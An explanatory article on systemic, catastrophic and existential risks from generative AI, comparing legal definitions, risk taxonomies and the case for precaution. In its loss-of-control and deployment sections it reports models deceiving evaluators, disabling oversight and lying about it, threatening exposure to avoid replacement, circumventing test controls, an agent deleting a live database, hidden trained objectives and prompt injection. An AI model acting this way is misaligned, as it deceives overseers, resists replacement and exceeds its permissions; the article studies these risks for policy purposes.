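# Systemic and existential risks from generative AI, and whether safeguards must come before the harm

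## What systemic, catastrophic and existential risk mean, and why timing is disputed

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or actions after learning patterns from large amounts of data. Most earlier AI did one job, but the most capable generative systems are general-purpose, so a single model can summarise a contract, draw a picture, repair a program and answer a chemistry question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, describes how developers build these models by deep learning. Examples pass through layers of connected units, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections, called weights. Because no one writes the resulting skills by hand, developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training.

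Some generative AI systems now work as agents, which plan their own steps towards a goal and carry them out with the tools they have. An agent can browse the web, run code, operate a computer or direct other agents, and a person may check the work only at the end. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and by one measurement the length of the software tasks that leading agents can finish has been doubling every four to seven months.

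Risk has two parts, how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, combines the two without specifying how. The simplest method is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people then equals a certain loss of ten people every year. Many people would refuse to treat these alike, and one of the reasons is important for AI. Regulators and insurers can learn from ten deaths a year, but they may have no record of the rare event to learn from until it happens.

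### Systemic and catastrophic risk

"Systemic risk" has two current meanings, and a risk can easily fit one but not the other. Bengio and colleagues use the term for risk that results from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Their two cases are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Such harm can occur without anyone intending it or any system breaking. Their definition depends on how harm arises and sets no minimum size. It excludes cyberattacks, weapons and AI systems that escape control, however large the damage, because they class these as malicious use or malfunction.

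The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples, so misuse and malfunction count. The definition excludes harm from ordinary models. If millions of toys contained a small, dated chatbot that made children lonelier, the harm would be society-wide but would fall outside the definition because it wouldn't come from high-impact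 capabilities.

EU legislators chose to judge whether a model is advanced enough by the amount of computation used to train it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion elementary steps of arithmetic. The Commission estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. It can also designate a model below the threshold, and must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date.

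California's legislature preferred the word "catastrophic" and attached numbers to it. The statute is SB 53, and its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Size alone is not enough. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

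- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model here is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

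The numbers came from bargaining as much as from science. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill required more than 100 casualties. The "single incident" condition has odder effects than the exact figure. If a thousand separate incidents each seriously injured 40 people, 40,000 people would be hurt, but no incident would meet the casualty threshold. Slow harms such as lost jobs or a decline in public trust do not qualify.

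### Existential risk

Neither law is meant to define the worst case. The usual definitions come from two philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom described an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord distinguishes between extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia they cannot escape.

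Both versions depend mainly on permanence. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, but it was not an existential catastrophe because Europe recovered. If AI systems permanently took over all important decisions from humans, that could qualify even if nobody had died. A death toll therefore can't determine whether a disaster is existential, and much of the argument about existential risk from AI is about whether a given disaster would be irreversible.

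### One power failure under four definitions

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to find weaknesses in the control software of a regional electricity grid and cuts the power for two weeks in January. Eighty people die in unheated homes and in hospitals that run out of generator fuel. Burst pipes and ruined equipment cost more than $1 billion.

Bengio and colleagues would not call this a systemic risk, even though a whole region loses power, because a few people caused it through deliberate misuse. Under EU law it very probably is one, provided the attack depended on capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The event meets both numerical thresholds in California's statute but may still fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. If the criminals directed the model at every step, humans oversaw the cyberattack and the model did not evade anyone's control. A court might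 decide that an attacker's supervision is not "meaningful human oversight", but the definition doesn't require that reading. The event is not existential by anyone's definition, because power is restored.

Small changes to the story change which definitions it meets. Strictly, the definitions apply to risks, not events, so "yes" below means that the risk of such an event would have met the definition before the event happened.

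| What happens | Systemic risk (Bengio and colleagues) | Systemic risk (EU law) | Catastrophic risk (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers steer a frontier model at every step | No, malicious use | Very probably | Probably not, humans supervised it |
| Attackers launch an agent and leave it to run | No, malicious use | Very probably | Yes |
| The same agent, on a model whose training took 5 × 10^25 operations | No, malicious use | Probably, since the model is above the EU line | No, the model is below 10^26 |
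| No attack: utilities everywhere rely on the same AI software, staff have lost the skill to do without it, and it fails | Yes, at least in part | Only if the danger is specific to the most advanced models | No, there is no attack, crime or escape from control |

In every row of the table, eighty people die. Two people can agree on all the facts of such a case and still disagree about whether it is "systemic" or "catastrophic", so any claim that the law already covers catastrophic AI risk depends on the definition it uses.

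### The evidence dilemma

Even if the definitions were settled, governments would still have to decide when to act, and on how much evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Their 2026 report belongs to a series that began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writing team had full discretion over the content, and the report recommends no policy. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered. This narrower scope matters to readers who consider those the main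 danger.

Policymakers face a dilemma because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their effects on society accumulates slowly. If they act too early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues do not say which error is worse.

Training thresholds show how an early rule can become outdated. The number of operations used to train a model is a reasonable proxy for its ability as long as developers improve their models mainly by training bigger ones. Bengio and colleagues found that, since January 2025, gains had come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. The training total excludes computation done while answering, so the threshold tracks ability less well than it once did. The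 EU's drafters anticipated this kind of change and provided for amendments, which helps, but companies and regulators will by then have organised their work around the old threshold. Early action can also do harm that nobody notices. The United Nations panel records that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. If a poorly designed restriction delayed such a tool, people would lose their sight and no one would record it as an AI incident.

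The reasons not to wait for proof of danger are equally concrete. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and run. Nobody can recall these open-weight models, even if proof of danger arrives six months after release. Their safeguards are also easier to remove, and people can use them where no one is monitoring. Rapid progress adds to the problem because evidence goes out of date. If the length of software tasks that agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, a study that takes a year to run and publish will describe agents that have already been replaced by ones able to handle tasks three to eight times as long.

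Waiting does not always settle the question, either. The UN panel compares two findings about jobs. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw relative employment declines of roughly 15%, while effects on employment, hours and wages in Danish data were close to zero. The panel reads the contrast as a sign that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may well be right, but it means a government could wait for the data and still not know what would happen in its own country.

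The panel is newer than Bengio's group. The UN General Assembly established it in 2025, and its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it and cannot cover military uses of AI, so a blackout caused by an army's hackers would be outside its remit. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027.

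The panel mainly adds an explanation of why evidence is slow to arrive. Companies hold most of the information about their own models and largely design the tests. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they now score so close to full marks on many tests that the results no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and some deceive. The panel proposes tests in changing, realistic environments, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and continued measurement after release. It judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It also points out that mistakes with AI are not always reversible, and that evidence is thin for the remedies as well as the dangers. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument but little measurement of their real-world effects. This is somewhat at odds with its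 conclusion that most of the instruments governments need already exist.

The two reports should not count as independent sources, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* when it sets out the dilemma. The emphasis did shift, however. The panel's executive summary and the press release from the United Nations (2026) both stress the danger that evidence will come too late and omit the damage that a premature rule can do. At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres went further and told governments "Do not wait," which the panel did not recommend.

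### Acting before harm or after it

Anticipatory risk management means putting safeguards in place before anyone has observed the harm they address. Reactive risk management means letting people use a technology, watching for harm and correcting it. In the blackout case, an anticipatory developer would test a model's hacking ability before release and withhold it if the results were bad. A reactive developer would release the model, track attacks, close the attackers' accounts and repair the software they had exploited. Real policy mixes the two. By April 2026, new models had found many unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. That month, developers withheld the models from the general public and gave selected organisations access so that those organisations could fix their software first. The developers acted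 before observing the harm, but they were responding to abilities that testers had already seen.

Acting before harm occurs has worked fairly well in some other fields. The UN panel describes programmes that send cash or food when forecasts point to drought, before crops fail. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that households then eat better and skip fewer meals. But droughts recur, so forecasters can check their methods against hundreds of past seasons. There are no past AI catastrophes to check predictions against. Bostrom saw this lack of precedent as a reason to act early, because trial and error cannot work for existential risks if no one is in a position to learn after the first error. That is hard to dispute for a truly existential event, but it doesn't show how likely such an event is, and smaller failures may give warning first.

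So the disagreement over timing comes down to three questions, and people who share every definition above still answer them differently.

Tests before release can make an AI system look more or less dangerous than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that these tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. They also report that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

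Harms from AI differ in how much time they leave for correction. A loss of jobs over ten years leaves time for retraining and new laws. An attack on the power grid leaves hours to respond, although engineers can still strengthen the grid before the next attack. A permanent loss of control over AI systems would leave no time to correct it.

Do early measures work without imposing a greater burden than people will tolerate? In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is very hard to know whether those safeguards have stopped anyone, because when no attack happens, either a safeguard prevented it or nobody was going to try.

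## The main categories of risk, and how design and use change them

Biological weapons appear on almost every official list of dangers from general-purpose AI. The lists otherwise differ a good deal, and the differences affect which dangers companies test for.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers scams and fake intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks cover the effects on jobs and human autonomy.

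The EU has a shorter list in its Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the Code with more than 1,400 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The part for the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow the Code must always assess these four and look for others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's examples of other risks include risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power.

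The longest of the three lists came from an early survey of academic writing, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). Uuk and colleagues began with 1,781 documents, kept 86 and sorted the risks in them into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They recorded what researchers had written and deliberately did not judge its plausibility.

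| Danger | Bengio and colleagues | EU Code's four specified risks | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Malicious use | Yes | Warfare |
| Cyberattack | Malicious use | Yes | Security |
| Mass manipulation | Malicious use | Yes | Information, democracy |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Yes | Control |
| Accidents under competitive pressure | No category of its own | No | Partly security, which includes arms races |
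| Concentration of power | No category of its own | No, but among the further examples | Power |
| Job losses | Systemic risk | No, though the further examples include economic security | Economy |
| Discrimination | Outside the 2026 report's scope | No, but among the further examples | Discrimination |

### Why the lists differ

Much of the difference comes from what each list is for. The EU's drafters were writing duties for an assumed 5 to 15 companies under the AI Act's provisions on systemic risk, which cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A company can test a model's hacking ability before release, but not its effect on wages in 2030. A literature survey doesn't have to exclude risks on these grounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 experts to rate risks, used a research taxonomy with 24 subdomains because the researchers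 found the EU's risk tiers and similar frameworks too narrow, too tied to particular regulations or pitched at the wrong level of detail.

The lists also classify risks by different criteria. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. A list organized by cause would count this as malicious use if a criminal launched the agent, and as a malfunction if the agent did it unprompted. A list organized by consequence would put both cases under damage to critical services. For this reason, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 74 frameworks and which *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes as the most comprehensive recent effort, uses two schemes. One records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether they intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other records the area of life harmed.

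Few lists of risks sort them by a single principle. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an international organisation based in Beijing, sets out five areas that it says reflect the impact of risks, but the first, misuse and crime, is a cause. Uuk and colleagues have a category for irreversible change, but a war or a loss of control might also be irreversible. Because the categories can overlap, a list of 13 doesn't necessarily describe more danger than a list of four.

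The EU and Bengio and colleagues define loss of control differently. For the EU, the risk arises when humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a model kept running despite a shutdown command until an engineer cut the power, that would arguably fit the EU's wording, but it would not fit the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because the engineer had an easy way to regain control.

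A better way to compare the dangers is to follow each one from its start to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step in such a chain needs its own evidence, including the last step, from catastrophe to existential catastrophe. People live in many places and circumstances, and they adapt, so an argument for extinction has to explain why nobody survives or recovers.

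### How misuse could reach catastrophic scale

Someone who wanted to cause a biological catastrophe would need a workable plan, then materials and equipment, then the practical skill to make a biological agent that works. Once released, the agent would have to reach a great many people, and health authorities would have to fail to contain it.

AI helps most clearly with the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Specialised models trained on biological data also help with design. Researchers have used one to generate a substantially modified virus, although it infects only bacteria. Many of these tools are easy to get, and a survey of 375 of them found that only 3% had any safeguards.

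The least certain step is turning good advice into a working weapon. Someone has to obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult physical work, and experts disagree about how much these barriers now hold people back. Realistic trials could breach weapons treaties, so researchers mostly measure how much AI helps people with similar but harmless tasks. Past attacks provide little evidence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites the anthrax letters of 2001. Despite the sender's sophisticated equipment and expert knowledge, the letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, but the sender may not have been trying to cause mass deaths.

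Cyberattackers can choose a target, find a weakness, get in and keep their access entirely through computers. To cause a catastrophe, they would then have to disable something like a power grid or a payment system over a wide area and for longer than its backups last.

Evidence for the early steps is strong. In one competition, an AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with humans stepping in only for the main decisions. A year later, the World Internet Conference reported that frontier models had carried out multi-step attacks by themselves on practice networks without active defenders, but could not yet complete a full attack on a well-defended target.

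Most of the doubt concerns the final step. The Stuxnet worm, which Chin uses as a precedent, reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010. It showed that software can destroy machinery, but it hit only one kind of equipment at one site. A catastrophe would require damage that spreads faster than engineers can repair it. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and Bengio and colleagues think no one can yet say which side will gain more.

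Mass manipulation takes more steps to cause large-scale harm than people tend to assume. Someone has to produce persuasive material, put it in front of a large audience and change what that audience believes. The new beliefs then have to change what people do, and their actions have to result in something like a war, the collapse of a government or mass refusal of a vaccine during an epidemic.

In experiments, AI-written content has been as effective as human writing at changing beliefs, and people who know a lot about AI are as easy to deceive as anyone else. Labeling content as AI-generated has not reduced the effect. But how changed beliefs affect real-world outcomes is poorly understood, because outside an experiment people also hear rival messages, talk to their friends and ignore most of what they see. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a fake video showed the candidate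 Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The platform removed it after users reported it, and Connolly won.

But a manipulator might not need a mass audience. The EU's definition of harmful manipulation also covers attempts to deceive "high-stakes decision-makers". A forged recording that convinced one head of government that an attack had begun would skip most of the steps that mass manipulation requires. Whether such a forgery worked would depend on how well a few officials checked it.

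### A simple model of misuse

The same arithmetic applies to all these kinds of misuse:

**expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

Expected harm is an average. If there are 100 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year, though the actual figure will vary.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a fuller version for nine kinds of cyberattack. They split "attempts" into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one launches in a year, which gives four factors. For each kind of attack, they estimated the harm with little or no AI, then asked how AI of a given ability would change each factor. In seven of the nine cases, the AI available at the time raised the expected harm. The factors behind the increase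 varied. In some cases attacks succeeded more often, while in others attackers launched more of them or could take on larger and better-defended victims.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one kind of attack, and language models playing experts did so for the others. One useful result is that the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance of success. Tests of a model's abilities mainly help estimate the chance of success, so they do little to resolve the larger disagreements about quantities.

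The number of attempts matters because it multiplies any uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of success compared with the other tools they could use. The numbers in the example below are all invented. AI raises the success rate of two groups by the same 0.1 percentage points, and each success costs $1 million.

| Invented numbers | Expert teams | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 10,000 |
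| Chance of success without AI | 20% | 0.1% |
| Expected successes without AI | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of success with AI | 20.1% | 0.2% |
| Expected successes with AI | 2.01 | 20 |
| Added harm per year | $10,000 | $10 million |

The amateurs make a thousand times as many attempts, so the same uplift adds a thousand times as much harm. A test comparing the two groups' success rates would still show the experts far ahead, so someone who looked only at ability could easily conclude that the amateurs didn't matter.

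The result depends on how much AI helps each group and how much damage each success does. If AI instead raised each group's existing chance by a tenth, to 22% and 0.11%, the added harm would be $200,000 for the experts and $1 million for the amateurs, a gap of only five to one. If experts did a thousand times as much damage as amateurs with each success, the original uplift would add $10 million of harm in both groups. So the number of people who can try is a reason for concern mainly when the uplift is largest for amateurs, or when an amateur's success would do as much damage as an expert's.

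When a single success would be catastrophic, the chance of at least one success is more useful than an average. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 100,000 (another invented number), the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.01% with ten attempts and about 9.5% with 10,000. If AI doubles p, these become about 0.02% and 18%.

The number of steps in an attack also affects who is likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risk, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled attackers who must complete a series of steps. When there are many steps, the most likely culprit is a highly capable actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

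To see why, suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert gets through each step 95% of the time and an amateur 50% of the time, and that there are 100 amateurs for every expert. Over ten steps, the expert succeeds about 60% of the time and each amateur about once in a thousand tries, so a success is about six times as likely to come from the expert as from the 100 amateurs combined. Over three steps, the expert succeeds 86% of the time and each amateur 12.5% of the time, so a success is about 15 times as likely to come from one of the amateurs. An AI system that completes several steps for its user could therefore change which people the police and intelligence services need to worry about.

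### Loss of control, competitive accidents and concentration of power

Loss of control can happen without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for it: AI systems must have the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. For example, a developer might train a system that ends up pursuing something other than what the developer intended. Tests could miss this, perhaps because the system can recognise a test, and people could then connect it to other computers, bank accounts and equipment. Shutdown would prevent the system from achieving its goal, so it might hide what it is doing, copy itself or gain enough resources that nobody can switch it off.

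Two of the three conditions now look more likely. AI systems are becoming more capable, and people give agents access to make them more useful. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. By August, according to the World Internet Conference, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which models under test had affected real systems outside the test. The OpenAI model had circumvented its controls, while Anthropic's models reached outside systems because the test environments were misconfigured. Humans did not permanently lose control in either company's case.

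Propensity is harder to establish. Models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but researchers had told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models have also threatened to reveal secrets to avoid replacement, but in fictional companies that researchers had designed for the purpose. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not that a system would persistently pursue a conflicting goal in ordinary use, against people trying to stop it. The theoretical argument is that resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system has reason to seek them. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a capable system could behave this way but deny that every capable system must.

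Chin objects instead that arguments for a sudden AI takeover usually present it as the default result of building a superintelligence, without spelling out the physical steps. To write a step-by-step version, Chin had to borrow the plot from a work of fiction. Experts range from those who find the whole idea implausible to those who think human extinction is a realistic outcome. People could also lose control gradually, by delegating one decision after another, even if no system ever resisted them.

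A competitive accident can happen even if the AI systems involved have no hidden goals. For example, two armies might each believe that the other is about to deploy a faster system. Each might then cut its testing from months to weeks and stop requiring human approval for every action, because waiting would give the other side an advantage. If one system has a fault that longer testing would have found, it could mistake an exercise for an attack and respond. The other side's system would respond in turn, and the exchange would be well under way before any officer understood it. Uuk and colleagues found this concern in the literature, where writers call the first stage a "race to the bottom". Companies can race in the same way, though the results would be less violent.

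The competitive pressure is well documented, but it is much less clear whether an accident would escalate too fast for anyone to stop it. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one large sale and to each other, and US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding in less than half an hour. The crash moved too fast for human judgment, but its losses were mostly reversible, unlike the damage from a missile strike. Better-behaved models would not remove this danger, because it comes from people deciding to skip precautions. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki treat competitive deployment as a separate pathway from misaligned AI.

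Concentration of power begins when a company, government or small group controls the most capable AI systems and uses them to gain money, intelligence or military strength. The group then uses AI to do work that once required soldiers, officials and employees, who could have refused. Courts, voters and rivals lose their means of resisting. If the group makes its position permanent, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

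Bengio and colleagues also discuss tampering, in which a small group could interfere with a model's training so that it covertly serves the group's aims after other people have adopted it. Researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models, but nobody has established that tampering would work in practice, and some experts think ordinary security measures would prevent it.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that such power would be permanent. In early 2026 the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best models with published weights, so a technical lead can disappear quickly. But a group that immediately used its lead to disarm its opponents would not need to keep it for long. Few of the many people who have seized power in the past kept it permanently, but none of them had machines that could replace their supporters, so it is hard to know how reassuring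 this history is.

### One model in four settings

These chains depend on more than a model's abilities. The EU's Code also tells companies to consider which tools a model can use, how they release it, how closely people oversee it, how many users it has, and how many people might want to misuse it. The four settings below involve the same hypothetical model, which is very good at finding flaws in software. A training threshold like the EU's would treat it the same way in all four, because the amount of computation used to train it doesn't change.

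Suppose first that the developer offers the model only as a chatbot, on its own servers, and monitors how people use it. This mainly lowers an attacker's chance of success. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter its answers and close suspicious accounts, and a correction reaches every user at once. Some people will still get through by rewording a request or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. Strict filters can also block legitimate work, because a hospital technician looking for flaws to repair asks many of the same questions as a criminal who wants to exploit them.

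When a business connects the same model to its email, code and databases and lets it work as an agent, misuse attempts increase because the agent can try one target after another without its owner doing anything. Each accident can also do more harm, since a mistake takes effect before anyone has read it. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform then separated live databases from development databases, which left the model's abilities unchanged but limited the damage a similar mistake could do. Outsiders can add to the danger by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read. The business that deploys the agent has the most influence over these risks because it decides what the agent can access and which actions need a person's approval. The developer can help by making the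 safer options the default.

If the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model unmonitored and remove its safeguards, so attempts at misuse can become both more common and more likely to succeed. The developer has little influence after release, but beforehand it can test a version without safeguards, give access to small groups first, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. In one study, filtering the data was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards. After release, hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users but not determined ones. Defenders can also reduce the harm by fixing the flaws that the model can find, and they can use the same free model to do it. Publication also lets poorer countries and small laboratories adapt and study a model they could not afford to train. Bengio and colleagues think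 these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

In the last setting, hospitals, banks and electricity companies all build the model into their daily operations. Even without misuse, each failure does more harm because one fault or outage can affect many services at once. The World Internet Conference cites a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that a few suppliers dominate the chips, cloud services and trained models behind generative AI. Each user can limit its own exposure by keeping staff who can work without the model or by paying for a second supplier. But a hospital has no way of knowing that the ambulance service, the pharmacy and the power company all depend on the same model, whereas a regulator could find out by asking them.

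## The view that safeguards must come before proof of harm

If hospitals and power companies all depended on one AI model, a regulator could learn from the first bad outage and write better rules before the second. But some researchers think the worst dangers from AI would leave no chance to correct the rules afterward, so governments and companies must put safeguards in place before anyone can prove the harm. Their argument has four steps.

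1. Nobody can undo certain outcomes, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.
2. People usually learn to manage a danger from its early disasters, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.
3. AI capabilities may advance faster than laws, regulators and safety research can follow.
4. So people who wait for proof of harm may get it only when they can no longer use it.

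Nick Bostrom gave the first two steps their best-known form in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). The paper's rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and to treat other goals as secondary when acting for humanity as a whole. Toby Ord adds in *The Precipice* that protection from extinction is a global public good. Each country benefits from the others' precautions, so each has a reason to spend too little on its own. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten, and presents the figure as a rough judgement.

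Some people who build the technology support the third step. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

Waiting for proof of harm can be dangerous, but this justifies acting early only if some available safeguard would reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks. People can also have evidence of danger before they have proof of harm, for example from a laboratory test or a near miss.

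### Why irreversible choices call for extra caution

Economists worked out part of this argument for a different problem. In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a planner should develop wild land that nobody can restore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam would be worth 60, and that the valley it would flood is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or nothing. The valley is worth 50 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. But if a year of study would reveal the valley's value, and the delay would cost 5, waiting is better. Half the time the planner would keep a valley worth 100, and half the time build a dam worth 60. That averages 80, or 75 after the cost of the delay, compared with 60 for building now. Comparing averages leaves out the value of being able to choose later, with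 more knowledge.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in much the same position, since it can publish them later but cannot take them back once it has. The reasoning therefore supports delaying release while people study the model. It does not support every safeguard, because some are also hard to reverse. A legislature can let a testing requirement lapse after two years, but a world authority with the power to inspect every data centre might be as permanent as the dam.

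The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this reasoning into advice for regulators in "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006). Sunstein argues that when a harm would be irreversible, people should pay extra to keep their options open, as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later. When a harm would be catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it, regulators may reasonably concentrate on the worst case. But they must also weigh the precaution's expense and risks, including any catastrophe it might cause.

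### When acting early costs less than waiting

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on disputed facts. In this example, a danger has a 2% chance of being real and would cost 1,000 if it is. A safeguard costs 10 and would remove 80% of the harm, leaving 200.

A government that acts now pays the 10 for certain and has a 2% chance of losing the remaining 200:

**cost of acting now = 10 + 0.02 × 200 = 14**

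A government that waits pays nothing unless the danger is real. If it is real, there is a chance, q, that a warning arrives in time to apply the same safeguard. The government then pays 10 and loses 200. That total of 210 is 790 less than the 1,000 it would lose with no warning:

**cost of waiting = 0.02 × (1,000 − 790q)**

If a warning is impossible, waiting costs 20 and the government should act now. If a warning is certain, waiting costs only 4.2, because 98% of the time the government never has to buy the safeguard. Waiting is cheaper than acting now only if q, the chance of a usable warning, is above about 0.38.

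Now suppose the early safeguard removes only 30% of the harm. Acting now costs 10 + 0.02 × 700 = 24, which is more than waiting costs even when q is zero. The danger is as likely and as severe as before, but the safeguard is no longer worth buying. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom and Ord's arguments about extinction and still be right to reject a particular safeguard.

Each number stands for a disputed question. In the last column, only one number changes at a time and the others stay the same, with q at zero except in its own row.

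| Number | Disputed question | Waiting is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | How likely is the danger, and can anyone measure it in advance? | the chance is below 1.25% |
| 1,000 | How bad would it be, and could people recover? | the loss is below 625 |
| 10 | What does the safeguard cost, including benefits that people lose or get late? | the cost is above 16 |
| 80% | Does an early safeguard work against a danger nobody has yet seen? | it removes less than 50% of the harm |
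| q | Would harm come slowly enough to give a usable warning? | q is above about 0.38 |

The calculation also shows why the cost of a safeguard matters. At a 2% chance of losing 1,000, the average loss is 20, so even a perfect safeguard is worth at most 20. A halt to AI development would cost much more than a testing rule. If a halt cost 100 and worked perfectly, the danger would have to be more than 10% likely to justify it. The case for a halt therefore requires a higher probability of harm, or a larger loss, than the case for tests.

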